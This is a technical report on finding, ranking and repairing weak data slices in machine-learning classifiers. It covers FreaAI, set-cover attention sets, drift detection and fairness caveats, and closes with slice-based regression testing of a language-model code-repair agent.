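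A useful comparison would plant several kinds of weakness in the same data, including numeric bands that cross the prepared ranges, overlapping slices and XOR patterns. It would count the planted slices that each method finds and the false ones that remain after a check on new data. The small trees should do best on the numeric bands, and the lattice methods on combinations of categories, since they don't depend on arbitrary numeric codes. Until someone runs such a test, the type of data is the best basis for choosing a method. Small trees suit tables with many numeric features and unknown boundaries, SliceLine suits large tables of categories, and Divisi suits tables with too many columns for either.

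## Reducing thousands of slices to a short list

A slice search usually returns more rules than anyone can investigate. These are the averages over the 50 random splits in the drift study by Ackerman and colleagues:

| | Census | Frog calls | Mammography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records searched | 7,326 | 1,079 | 284 |
| Weak slices found | 187 | 771 | 29 |
| Errors that fall in at least one slice | 94.3% | 92.7% | 94.7% |
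| Features that appear in at least one slice | 100% | 99.4% | 20.5% |

No three-feature slices from the census or frog data passed the significance test. The third row gives the slices' combined error coverage, which is the share of all errors that fall in at least one slice. It is above 90% in all three datasets.

### What error coverage leaves out

Error coverage means little without the number of correct predictions in the same slices, because even a random 94% of the records covers about 94% of the errors.

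One slice can give very high coverage. On the full census test set, the largest two-feature slice that Ackerman and colleagues found with FreaAI holds 10,736 of the 14,653 records. To pass the accuracy filter, it needed an error rate of about 19.5%, so it must contain roughly 95% of the 2,178 errors. It also contains about 69% of the correct predictions. Its error rate is only about 1.3 times the average, and checking all of its records would take only about a quarter less work than checking the whole test set.

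A union can even have a lower error rate than every slice in it. Suppose two slices each have 100 records and 20 errors. If they share all 20 errors but no correct predictions, the union has 20 errors in 180 records, or 11%, which is below the census average of 15%. If they share all 80 correct predictions but no errors, the union has 40 errors in 120 records, or 33%.

Ackerman and colleagues report in their paper on attention rules that a search can return several thousand slices, which together often cover a large part of the dataset. The combined rules are also hard to read, even though each one is simple.

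### Near-duplicates

Many of the rules describe the same errors. A tree on age alone might produce "age 33 to 64", while a tree on age and occupation produces "age 34 to 63" with a condition on occupation that excludes almost nobody. Correlated features also produce redundant rules, as with "married" and "husband" in the Slice Finder results.

Godfrey, Golab and colleagues (2025), in *Model Slicing for Responsible AI*, a survey of slicing tools, give a toy example with 16 loan applications and three errors. Six slices with at least four records have below-average accuracy:

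| Slice | Records | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 30 to 50 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Men of European ethnicity | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Men | 9 | 3 | 67% |
| Aged 30 to 50 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| European ethnicity | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Over 50 | 5 | 1 | 80% |

The error counts add up to 12 because each of the three errors falls in several slices. The first two slices together cover six records, including all three errors, so a developer could ignore the other four slices.

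A simple way to test whether two slices are duplicates is to divide the number of records they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. For "men aged 30 to 50" and "aged 30 to 50", the result is 4/6, or 67%, which may look too low for duplicates. But both slices contain the same two errors, so the same calculation on errors alone gives 100%. Comparing errors is therefore the better test here, and the narrower slice is the one to keep because it includes fewer correct predictions.

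### Ranking by size and error rate

Ackerman and colleagues consider a slice more useful, all else being equal, if it has more records, a higher error rate and stronger statistical significance, and possibly if its errors appear in few other slices. Larger slices usually have lower error rates, so FreaAI gives each slice a rank between 0 and 1, based on a smooth curve fitted to the sizes and error rates of all slices found in the dataset. The rank is therefore relative to those slices, and a high rank in one dataset may not mean the same in another.

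Ackerman and colleagues also mention the Pareto front, which needs no weights. A slice is on the front if no other slice is at least as large and has at least as high an error rate, with one of the two strictly greater. Of the seven example slices from the census data in the FreaAI paper, four are on the front: age 33 to 64, the narrower slice that also requires 41 to 99 working hours, relationship in category 5, and 40 to 43 working hours with work class in category 5.

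The front excludes education category 10, with 174 people and an accuracy of 70.7%, because the relationship slice is larger (692 people) and less accurate (69.9%). It also excludes the capital gains slice, although that slice may describe a different group with a different problem. It keeps both age slices, even though one lies entirely inside the other. Any ranking that scores slices one at a time has this fault, because it doesn't account for errors that other slices already cover.

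Some tools select the slices on the list together. According to Godfrey and colleagues, InfoMoD selects the set that best summarises how accuracy varies across the dataset, including slices with unusually high accuracy. Such a list describes the classifier more fully, but slices that need no repair take up some of the space.

### Ranking with the Shapley value

Farchi, Narayanam and Nagalapatti proposed ranking slices by their Shapley value in 2021. Lloyd Shapley introduced this measure in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2020) describes it as a player's expected contribution when the players join in random order. For slice *i* among *K* slices, the formula is

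Shapley(*i*) = Σ |*S*|! (*K* − |*S*| − 1)! / *K*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every set *S* of other slices, and *v*(*S*) is the value of that set. The fraction with factorials is the probability that exactly the slices in *S* come before *i*.

One simple choice for *v* is the number of errors in the union. In a random order, the first slice that contains a given error gets the credit for it. If *k* slices contain the error, each is equally likely to come first, so each gets 1/*k* of the credit. In the loan example, five slices contain the first error, four contain the second, and three contain the third. "Men" contains all three and scores 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 = 0.78. "Men aged 30 to 50" scores 0.53, "men of European ethnicity" 0.45, and "over 50" 0.25.

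The scores of all six slices add up to three, the number of errors, so duplicates no longer inflate the total. But this choice of *v* ignores correct predictions, so "aged 30 to 50" also scores 0.53 despite its lower error rate. Dividing the credit can also rank a real weakness too low. If 40 near-identical slices contain the same 20 errors, each scores 0.5, less than a slice with one error that no other slice contains. An analyst should therefore merge duplicates before ranking.

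Subtracting a penalty for correct predictions from *v* would fix the first drawback without making the calculation harder. For a general *v*, though, the number of sets to evaluate doubles with each added slice. With 187 slices, each slice has about 10⁵⁶ sets, so the analyst has to estimate its value from a sample of random orders.

### Attention sets

Ackerman and colleagues turn the list into a single attention set, a group of records on which the classifier is especially likely to be wrong. The set is limited to a certain size, called the budget, such as 10% of the records. An attention rule, which can be a union of slices, selects the set. A developer can study the set to diagnose the classifier. In operation, the same rule can send new records to a person for checking or replace the classifier's prediction with a fixed default. The researchers compared ways of choosing the set but did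 not test any of these uses.

If an attention set has *n* records and contains *m* of the dataset's *M* errors, its error rate is *m*/*n* and its error coverage is *m*/*M*. Ackerman and colleagues combine the two in their harmonic mean:

harmonic mean = 2 × error rate × error coverage / (error rate + error coverage).

The paper prints a product instead of a sum in the denominator, but its results fit the sum. In its toy example, the classifier made 50 errors on 1,000 records:

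| | Budget of 5% | Budget of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the attention set | 37 | 99 |
| Errors in the set | 13 | 21 |
| Error rate | 35.1% | 21.2% |
| Error coverage | 26% | 42% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.299 | 0.282 |
| Error rate outside the set | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Overall error rate if a person corrects the set | 3.7% | 2.9% |

A random set of 99 records would cover about 10% of the errors, so the larger set does about four times as well as chance. The smaller set has the higher harmonic mean. The harmonic mean simplifies to 2*m*/(*n* + *M*), so adding records raises it only if their error rate is more than half its current value. The 62 extra records in the larger set contain eight errors, a rate of 12.9%, which is below the required 14.9%.

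The classifier is still more than twice as likely to be wrong on those 62 records as on the average record. If missing an error has serious consequences and people have time to check 99 records, the larger set is the better choice despite its lower harmonic mean. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that users could stop adding slices where the harmonic mean peaks. But on the census data, the harmonic mean for the slice-based methods tended to keep rising up to their maximum budget of 20%, so this rule would not have stopped them earlier.

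### Choosing slices with a greedy set cover

Their preferred algorithm treats the choice as a set-cover problem, in which a few sets must together contain as many of the required items as possible. The items here are the errors, and including correct predictions carries a cost. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an empty attention set.
2. For each remaining slice, count the errors and the correct predictions that it would add to the set.
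3. Divide the new errors by the new correct predictions, and choose the slice with the highest ratio.
4. Add the slice's records to the set and repeat from step 2, because the new counts have changed for every slice that overlaps it.
5. Stop when the next slice would take the set over the budget.

Four invented slices that would produce the toy example's attention sets show how this works. Each ratio gives new errors to new correct predictions:

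| Slice | Records | Errors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 10 | **10/15 = 0.67** | – | – |
| B | 24 | 9 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 0/4 = 0 | 0/4 = 0 |
| C | 16 | 5 | 5/11 = 0.45 | **3/9 = 0.33** | – |
| D | 70 | 10 | 10/60 = 0.17 | 9/56 = 0.16 | **8/54 = 0.15** |

Slice B has the second-highest error rate, but all its errors are also in A, so adding B after A would contribute only four correct predictions. The algorithm therefore chooses C, which brings the set to 37 records with 13 errors. Slice D would raise the total to 99 records, so it fits a 10% budget but not a 5% one. At 5%, the set stays 13 records short of the 50 allowed because the algorithm adds only whole slices.

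The ratio does not account for how many records support it. A slice that adds two errors and no correct predictions comes before one that adds 50 errors and ten correct predictions. The search that precedes this algorithm therefore needs a reasonable minimum support.

### Searching again after each choice

A set cover can only choose from slices that the search has already found. Another approach fits a new tree after each choice. Eberlein, Cito and Grunske (2025), in *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions*, describe a tool called MMDFAST that works in this way:

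1. Train a random forest to predict which records the classifier gets wrong, and keep the three features that contribute most to its splits.
2. Fit a small error tree to those features.
3. Choose the rule with the best combination of error rate and error coverage, with more weight on the error rate.
4. Remove the records that match the rule, and fit a new tree to the rest.
5. Stop when the rules together cover 60% of the errors.

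One dataset contains about 50,000 changes to Python software projects, and a classifier predicts with about 95% accuracy which of them will conflict with other changes. MMDFAST took two seconds to describe the classifier's errors with one short expression: files changed in parallel and more than one commit, or more than 23 added lines. The matching records have an error rate of 34.4% and cover 61.7% of the errors. These figures imply that the expression selects about 9% of the data, which would fit a budget of 10%. An older tool, MMD, took 37 minutes and reached an error rate of 18.6% and a coverage of 44.3%.

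MMDFAST is fast mainly because it ignores most of the features, so it can miss a weakness that affects a small group and depends on a feature with little influence overall. The later rules are also harder to interpret on their own. For example, the algorithm chose the condition on added lines for the records left over from the first rule, so the condition's error rate on all records may be different.

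A budget limits the number of records to check, whereas a coverage target lets the set grow until it contains enough errors. The method in *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) also removes the matching records after each round, but it accepts only rules with an error rate of at least 60% and stops when it finds no more or after 50 rounds. None of FreaAI's seven example slices from the census data would qualify, since their error rates range from 20% to 33%. To detect overfitting, the 2022 method learns its rules on 90% of the development data and checks them on the remaining 10%.

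### Six strategies on four datasets

Ackerman and colleagues compared six ways of choosing an attention set. Three use FreaAI's slices:

- **Set cover** applies the greedy algorithm.
- **Rank order** adds slices by their FreaAI rank, regardless of overlap.
- **Random order** adds the same slices in a random order.

The other three need no slices:

- **Low confidence** selects the records for which the classifier gave its predicted class the lowest probability.
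- **Worst label** selects the true classes with the highest error rates. It often fails because even one class exceeds the budget, and it requires the true class of every new record.
- **Random records** ignores the errors and serves as a check.

The classifier under test was a random forest. The researchers divided each dataset at random ten times, with 70% of the records for training, 15% for the build set and 15% for the evaluation set. The last column follows from the other figures:

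| Dataset | Records | Features | Classes | Error rate | Errors in each build set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 48,842 | 13 | 2 | 15% | about 1,100 |
| Credit card defaults | 30,000 | 23 | 2 | 19% | about 860 |
| Avila (copyists) | 21,867 | 10 | 12 | 3% | about 100 |
| Electrical grid | 10,000 | 12 | 2 | 12% | about 180 |

They chose attention sets at a series of budgets up to 20% and measured three qualities. Performance is the average error coverage on the build set as the attention set grows. Stability is the variation in that coverage between the ten build sets. Generalisability compares coverage on the build and evaluation sets:

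*G* = Σ (build coverage − evaluation coverage)² / Σ (build coverage)²,

where the sums run over the budgets and a lower value is better. A method called TOPSIS combined the three into one score. It ranks options by how close they come to an ideal option with the best value on every measure.

The three slice-based strategies scored best on the census, credit card and electrical grid data, and set cover did best overall. But their lead in error coverage was smaller on the evaluation sets, and they generalised poorly, which suggested overfitting. Ackerman and colleagues had instead expected rules on feature values to generalise better than other rules, because such rules directly target the relationship between the features and the errors.

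### Why the combined score favours overfitting

The combined score gives performance a weight of 0.6 and the other two measures 0.2 each. Performance and stability are both computed from the build sets, so only 0.2 of the weight depends on data the search did not use.

This favours the slice-based strategies. FreaAI selected the slices because they contained many errors in the build set, and the greedy algorithm then chose among them by counting the same errors again. Some of the slices' coverage on the build set is therefore due to chance, as is some of the high error rate of any slice selected by a search, so it overstates their coverage on new data. The low-confidence strategy doesn't use the correctness labels. It sorts the records by the classifier's probability and takes, for example, the lowest 10%, so its coverage on the build set is a fair estimate of its coverage on new data.

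The generalisability measure is too lenient to make up for this. Suppose a strategy covers 50% of the errors on the build set at every budget but only 35% on the evaluation set. It has lost 30% of its coverage, but *G* is only 0.09 because the formula squares the differences.

A fairer comparison would give the 0.6 weight to error coverage on the evaluation set. Ackerman and colleagues did measure that coverage, and the slice-based strategies performed more like the others on it. The experiment is good evidence that a set cover can condense many slices into a small group of records with many errors, but much weaker evidence that this group will contain more of the errors on new data than a group chosen by low confidence.

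An analyst can avoid the same mistake by judging the union on the evaluation set. The union's size also needs checking there, because a union that just fits the budget on one dataset can exceed it on another.

### When a confidence threshold works better

On Avila, unlike on the other datasets, low confidence and random order scored better than set cover and rank order. Besides the shortage of errors, Ackerman and colleagues point to Avila's carefully designed features, which may make the classifier both more accurate and more confident.

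A shortage of errors would also explain why random order did well. All three slice-based strategies draw on the same slices, so the order alone explains the difference between them. With only about 100 errors in a build set, the greedy algorithm may have chosen slices that happened to contain the most errors in that sample. But the number of errors may not be the whole explanation, because the slice-based strategies still had the best scores on the electrical grid data, which has only about 180 errors in each build set.

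A confidence threshold is a sensible first choice when errors are rare and the goal is to send doubtful predictions to a person. It requires errors only for checking that it works, and it uses no feature columns beyond those the classifier already uses. It can also fill a budget almost exactly, while a union of slices grows by a whole slice at a time. With a budget of 50 records, a threshold would select 50 unless several records had the same probability, but the set cover in the toy example selected 37.

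It works only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. To test this, a developer can compare the error rate on the 10% of evaluation records where the classifier is least confident with the overall error rate. If the two are similar, the classifier makes many of its mistakes with high confidence, and slices are more likely to find them. Slices are also the better choice when the classifier reports no probabilities or when the aim is to fix the classifier.

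## From a weak slice to a diagnosis and a repair

A slice rule locates errors but does not explain them. A classifier may do badly on people aged 33 to 64 because it saw too few of them in training, because some of their recorded incomes are wrong, or because a census form contains too little to predict a middle-aged person's income. Each explanation calls for a different response:

| Cause | Check | Response |
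|---|---|---|
| Too few training records | Retrain with half of the slice's training records, then with all of them, and see whether accuracy on new data is still rising | Collect more records |
| Wrong labels | Have someone relabel a random sample without seeing the old labels or the predictions | Correct the labels |
| Missing feature | Add a candidate column, retrain and compare accuracy on new data | Keep the column |
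| Model too simple | Train a larger model on the same records and compare accuracy on new data | Use the larger model, or a separate one for the slice |
| Outcome uncertain for anyone | Ask several experts to predict the outcome independently | Send the records to a person, or accept the errors |

Counting a slice's training records may not reveal that it has too few of the kind the classifier will meet in use. Ackerman, Barash and colleagues (2022), in *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car trained on Tokyo traffic and sold for use in European cities. A slice such as "pedestrian crossing" could have thousands of training records but none that resemble a crossing in Rome.

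Wrong labels can create a weak slice even where the classifier is good. With two classes, if a share *q* of the labels is wrong at random, a classifier with true accuracy *a* has a measured accuracy of

*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q*.

If a classifier's true accuracy on a slice is 95% but 10% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 86%. The sample for relabelling has to include correct predictions as well as errors. If the reviewer looks only at errors, every correction raises the measured accuracy, and the slice will seem to have a labelling problem even if its labels are no worse than those in the rest of the data.

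A missing feature and an uncertain outcome look the same in the table, because in both cases records with nearly identical values have different outcomes. Only a new column or an expert's knowledge can show whether anything would distinguish those records.

### Why married people are a weak slice

The largest weak slice that Slice Finder found in the census data was people married to a civilian, who account for 14,065 of the 30,000 records. Chung and colleagues take this to mean that the model can be improved for this group. They also note that the model fails for husbands and wives but not for people with other household roles.

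Income rates offer a simpler explanation. *PLUTO* (2014) breaks down income by sex and marital status in data with the same categories, apparently the same census extract. Among people with a civilian spouse, 47% of women and 45% of men have a high income. About 24% of people in the census data earn more than $50,000, so the rate among those without a civilian spouse must be about 6%.

| | Married to a civilian | Everyone else |
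|---|---|---|
| Share with a high income | about 45% | about 6% |
| Error rate from always predicting a low income | 45% | 6% |
| Log loss from predicting the group's rate for each person | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Married people's outcomes are split almost evenly, so a classifier needs much more information to predict them well. If it lowered the log loss in the last row by a fifth in both groups, the loss would be 0.55 for married people and 0.18 for the other group. The overall loss would be 0.35, the same as in the Slice Finder paper. Married people would still be a weak slice, despite the same relative improvement in both groups.

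This calculation shows that a high loss alone is poor evidence of a fault in the model. Before investigating a slice, an analyst should count its records in each class and compare the classifier with a constant guess. This slice may still be repairable, because a stronger model or another column might separate high earners from low earners.

### Comparing training and test accuracy

Ackerman and colleagues suggest in the FreaAI paper that developers also calculate a slice's accuracy on the training data. If the slice is weak there too, its support gives a hint about the remedy:

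- **Low support** suggests that the classifier needs more training data with the slice's characteristics.
- **High support** suggests that these records need separate logic, such as their own model or a hand-written rule.

The reasoning is plausible. Training minimises the total loss, and a handful of records contributes little to it, so the model may fit them poorly. If the model fits a large slice poorly, more records of the same kind are less likely to help.

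The published examples are weak, however. For low support, the paper lists a slice of the Avila data with 12 training records and an accuracy of 96.0%. One error among 12 would give 91.7%, so one of the two figures must be wrong. For high support, it lists the Avila slice mentioned earlier, whose two errors are hardly enough to justify building separate logic. Two other slices, from the frog calls, have one error each. Ackerman and colleagues did not test whether either remedy works.

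The comparison between training and test data is also of little use for random forests, because they fit their training data almost perfectly. A slice that is weak only on test data suggests overfitting or a difference between the two datasets, but a random forest will often produce that pattern. Each tree trains on a random sample that leaves out about 37% of the records, so the developer can easily avoid this problem by predicting each training record using only the trees that were not trained on it.

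High support does not identify the cause either. A large slice can be weak in training because the model is too simple, the labels are wrong, a feature is missing or the outcome is uncertain. In the census data, a second model for married people would face the same near-even split in outcomes if it used the same columns. It might not fix a poor fit in training, even though married people make up nearly half of the data and a weak slice that large would point to separate logic.

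### Separating weak models from weak features

Zhou, Blanchart and colleagues (2023) address part of this ambiguity in *Why is the prediction wrong?* by training a decision tree, which they call a meta-classifier, to assign individual errors to one of two causes. An error is due to a weak model if a larger model of the same type would get the record right and do better in cross-validation. It is due to "mixed-up" data if the two classes overlap in the available features, so that no larger model would help.

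Nobody knows the true causes of errors in ordinary data, so the researchers created them:

1. Split the dataset in half and train a strong model on each half. Remove the records that the other half's model gets wrong, and repeat until almost no errors remain.
2. Train a deliberately weakened model on the cleaned data, for example with fewer and shallower trees. Label its errors "weak model".
3. Remove the components of the features that vary the most, and train a strong model on what is left. Label its errors "mixed-up data".

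The meta-classifier's inputs describe a record's neighbourhood, usually the nearest 5% of the dataset, rather than the record's original features. They include how often the model is correct in that neighbourhood, how confident it is, and whether records of the same true class are closer than records of the other class. In a typical rule, an error counts as "weak model" if the model also makes mistakes nearby but the record is clearly closer to its own class. If the other class is at least as close, the error tends to count as "mixed-up data".

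The experiments used boosted trees and small neural networks on eight two-class datasets. The meta-classifier's precision and recall for the two causes were 88–91% when its training and test examples came from the same datasets. They fell to 77–80% when it trained on four datasets and diagnosed errors in the other four, and to 75–81% when it trained on errors from one type of model and diagnosed errors from the other.

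An analyst could diagnose every error in a slice this way and count the results, but misdiagnoses would distort the count. If a weak model caused 70% of the errors and the meta-classifier were right 80% of the time for either cause, it would attribute only 62% to a weak model. Real errors also have causes that the experiment excluded. The cleaning step removed the records most likely to have wrong labels or uncertain outcomes, and the method covers only underfitted models, which do poorly on both training and test data.

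For a data table, it is usually simpler to train the larger model and check whether its accuracy on the slice improves. The meta-classifier is more useful when retraining takes a lot of time or compute.

### Repairs and their side effects

A developer can respond to a weak slice without changing the model, either by sending the slice's records to a person, as with the attention sets described earlier, or by restricting where the model operates. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that fails to recognise stop signs in snow. Its maker could delay the launch in snowy regions while it collects more images there.

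Among other repairs, Yang and colleagues list new features, extra data for the slice and, for language models, changes to the prompt. For image classifiers, LADDER (2025) either reweights the training images or builds a balanced set for further training. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) reports that the balanced set worked better than reweighting.

A repair that adds images chosen by slice needs to be compared with one that adds random images. In HiBug2's experiment with bear photographs, adding random images produced nearly two thirds of the gain from adding images chosen by slice. Some slices can also get worse even when overall performance improves.

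Johnson and colleagues, citing work from 2022, warn that a repair based on a wrong hypothesis can waste effort or even worsen the model for other groups. A repair based on a correct hypothesis can also do harm. In the first loan example, the slice "online and employed under two years" has 40 errors in 100 records, and the other 900 records have 80. Suppose the developer gives the slice more weight in training, and the retrained model makes 25 errors inside it and 100 outside. The slice's error rate falls by 15 percentage points and the rate elsewhere rises by only 2.2, but total errors rise from 120 to 125.

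If a slice holds a share *w* of the records, a repair reduces the total number of errors only if

*w* × (fall in the error rate inside) > (1 − *w*) × (rise in the error rate outside).

If a slice contains a tenth of the data, losing one percentage point of accuracy outside it cancels a nine-point gain inside it. A developer may still accept this trade if errors in the slice are more serious than errors elsewhere.

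A separate model for the slice avoids this problem, because the original model still handles everything else. But the separate model has fewer records to learn from, and it creates a hard boundary, so two people aged 64 and 65 with otherwise identical records could receive quite different predictions.

#### Measuring a repair

The search favours groups whose error rates are high by chance, so comparing the old model's error rate on the build set with the new model's rate on later data would overstate the improvement. Both models should instead be tested on the same new records.

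Suppose the evaluation set contains 200 records from the slice. The new model corrects 25 of the old model's errors and makes 10 new ones, so it makes 15 fewer errors overall. If the two models were equally good, each of these 35 changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error, and the chance of 10 or fewer new errors would be 0.8%. The developer should make the same comparison for the other slices on the short list and for the records outside all of them.

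### Accuracy gaps and fairness

Chung and colleagues propose using slice finding to detect discrimination. They use equalized odds, which requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in two groups. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier identifies. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly marks as positive. They argue that accuracy is a weighted sum of such rates, so a gap in accuracy means the rates differ. On this basis, they flag the slice of men as a sign of discriminatory behaviour.

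The argument overlooks the weights. The correct formula is

accuracy = *b* × (true positive rate) + (1 − *b*) × (true negative rate),

where *b* is the base rate, the share of actual positives in the group. The true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate. (The paper gives the false positive rate as one minus the true positive rate, which is actually the false negative rate.) Three invented groups show what can go wrong:

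| Group | Base rate | True positive rate | True negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 90% | 87% |
| C | 50% | 90% | 60% | 75% |

Groups A and B satisfy equalized odds exactly, yet their accuracies differ by 12 points because this classifier does better on negatives and a larger share of group B is negative. Groups A and C have the same accuracy but violate equalized odds. An accuracy gap proves that two groups' true positive or false positive rates differ if their base rates are equal, but not otherwise.

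In the census data, high incomes are more common among men than among women. *PLUTO* reports that about 62% of the men are married but only 15% of the women. If unmarried men and women both have the 6% rate estimated above, about 30% of men and 12% of women have a high income. Predicting 30% for every man and 12% for every woman would give log losses of 0.61 and 0.37. The classifier's losses were 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, about a third and two fifths lower. The difference in income rates therefore probably accounts for most of the gap in loss between the sexes. To find out whether the classifier meets equalized odds, a developer has to calculate the false positive and false negative rates for each sex.

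Weak slices can still suggest where to look for bias. Others had already identified being under 25 as a source of bias in the Statlog credit data, and FreaAI found weak slices there at ages 21 and 22, with accuracies of 25% and 43% compared with 76% overall. These slices contain only four and seven people, and Ackerman and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal. They also point out that the data itself may be biased. If a lender unfairly refused loans to one group and the labels record those decisions, a classifier that repeats them will have high accuracy, and a search for errors will not reveal the bias.

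### Detecting drift without new labels

After deployment, the incoming data may change and accuracy may fall, which developers call drift. Measuring the fall directly requires new labels, which are often slow or expensive to obtain. But a developer can count how many new records match a slice rule without labels, because the rule uses only feature values.

Suppose the loan slice grows from 10% to 20% of applications, and the error rates inside and outside stay at 40% and 8.9%. The overall error rate then rises from 12% to

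0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 8.9% = 15.1%.

In their drift study, Ackerman and colleagues turn this idea into a test:

1. Find the weak slices in a labelled baseline dataset.
2. Count the share of records in each slice, in the baseline and in the new data.
3. Test each slice for a change in its share. To detect falling accuracy, test only for growth.
4. Apply Holm's correction for the number of slices, and report drift if any slice has changed significantly.

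The correction means that a larger change is needed for significance. If a slice held 100 of 1,000 baseline records, an increase to 130 of 1,000 new records would be significant in a single test at the 0.05 level. After correcting for 187 slices, the average number the researchers found in the census data, the slice would need to hold about 150.

#### The drift experiments

The researchers tried the method on the census, frog-call and mammography data. Using the random splits described earlier, they searched one half of each dataset for slices and altered the other half to simulate drift.

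In one experiment, they shuffled values within columns. This can produce improbable records, such as a ten-year-old with 12 years of education, but it leaves each column's distribution unchanged. They varied the share of rows and columns shuffled from 10% to 100%. The method detected drift more often as they shuffled more of the data, especially when they chose different rows for each column. It was more sensitive on the census data than on the other two datasets.

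In the no-shuffling condition, the method flagged drift more often than its significance level should allow. Ackerman and colleagues attribute this to their resampling, which duplicated some records and dropped others. The explanation is reasonable, but it means the experiment did not measure the false alarm rate on fresh data from an unchanged source.

The other experiment simulated falling accuracy. The researchers resampled the second half with more misclassified records, multiplying the odds of an error by up to ten. These are the resulting error rates:

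| Dataset | Original error rate | Odds doubled | Odds multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 14.9% | 25.9% | 63.6% |
| Frog calls | 1.9% | 3.7% | 16.2% |
| Mammography | 41.5% | 58.7% | 87.7% |

The method could detect the increase in all three datasets, but it needed a much larger multiplier for the frog data than for the other two. Doubling the odds there adds less than two percentage points to the error rate, so the slices barely grow.

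This is fair evidence that errors also concentrate in the same slices in the half of the dataset that wasn't used to find them. It is weaker evidence about real drift, because the researchers lowered accuracy by adding more errors of the kinds already present. In real drift, new records could belong to a group that no slice covers, or customers could behave differently while their feature values stay the same, for example by defaulting more often in a recession. In either case, the slices would not grow and the method would give no warning.

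It can also raise a false alarm. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that if slices come to overlap less, each can grow while total errors fall. They suggest responding to an alarm by having an expert label a sample of the new data, or by retraining. Labelling is the better first step because it shows whether accuracy has fallen.

### What people conclude from a slice

A diagnosis also depends on how people interpret the slices. Johnson and colleagues tested this with 15 computer science students who had experience in machine learning. The students had to describe in words a group of images on which a neural network did badly. The network had been trained to recognise objects in everyday photographs, and the students saw slices for airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

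Each student saw 12 slices, one at a time, with up to 20 images in each. A third of the slices came from Domino and a third from PlaneSpot, two algorithms that cluster similar images while taking the model's errors into account. The rest were random sets of misclassified images. The students did not know which method had produced which slice. For each slice, they wrote a hypothesis, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the images that matched it.

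The researchers then collected up to 40 images that matched each description, whether or not the model classified them correctly. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had at least 15 matching images and could be checked.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Images that matched the hypothesis, out of 20 |
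|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino and PlaneSpot both produced slices that were easier to describe than random errors, but about half of the hypotheses from PlaneSpot were wrong.

Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the slice was convincing. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. The students also often disagreed. Three of them saw each slice. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms, and each gave a different one for 30%.

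Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms mislead people by favouring examples the model got wrong. From a large group of broccoli photographs, for instance, an algorithm may pick mainly the misclassified ones. The slice then seems to show that the model fails on the whole group, even if it classifies most of the other photographs correctly.

#### How far this applies to table rules

A rule on columns avoids this trap because it selects every record that meets its conditions, including those the classifier gets right. The accuracy for "age 33 to 64" is the accuracy on everyone in that age range in the test set. Users also don't have to guess what the records have in common, so they should agree on which group the slice describes. This advantage shrinks when software or a language model has to tag images to fill in the columns, since the tags may be wrong.

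People still have to explain the rule, and the study's warning does apply to that step. One developer may read "age 33 to 64 and 41 to 99 working hours" as a problem with overtime pay, while another thinks of business owners. The slice is consistent with both explanations but doesn't establish either. The study did not test how people explain table rules, so we don't know how often they get them wrong.

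Johnson and colleagues recommend looking for counter-evidence, meaning examples that meet the hypothesis's conditions but contradict its prediction. This is often easy with tabular data. If overtime is the cause, the classifier should also do badly on younger people who work long hours. A developer can write a rule that selects these people and count the errors on new data. If accuracy is normal for them, overtime alone doesn't explain the failure.

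### Choosing tests for language model systems

Slices can also help decide which tests to repeat after a change. Software teams rerun old tests to catch regressions, which are things that used to work and no longer do. For systems built on language models, running every test can be expensive, and a single failure is weak evidence of a regression because the outputs vary. CASPER, published in August 2026, groups the tests into slices and estimates on which slices a change has made the system worse.

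Muse and colleagues apply it to Mini-swe-agent, a program in which a language model repairs software. The tests are the 500 reported bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, and a repair passes if the corrected code passes the checks for that bug. The method works as follows:

1. Run all tests on the old version and calculate ten measures of the program's behaviour from its logs, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how often it edits the same file.
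2. Divide the tests into slices of between 5 and about 20. An evolutionary search looks for slices with similar behaviour and nearly uniform outcomes, so that the tests in each slice mostly pass or mostly fail.
3. After a change, run one to four tests from each slice on the new version.
4. Rank the slices by how likely the change is to have made them worse, based on the new outcomes and the change in behaviour.

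These slices differ from the rules in the rest of the report. Every test belongs to exactly one slice, strong slices are as useful as weak ones, and no readable rule describes them.

The researchers studied four changes, two to the language model and two to the instructions it receives:

| Change | Bugs repaired before | Bugs repaired after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model family | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
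| Newer model, same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First change of instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second change of instructions | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the four changes improved the overall result, yet each made some slices worse. Some of these regressions may be noise, because a slice counts as worse if it has even one more failure than before. The search is also designed to create slices in which every test passed, so any new failure in them counts as a regression.

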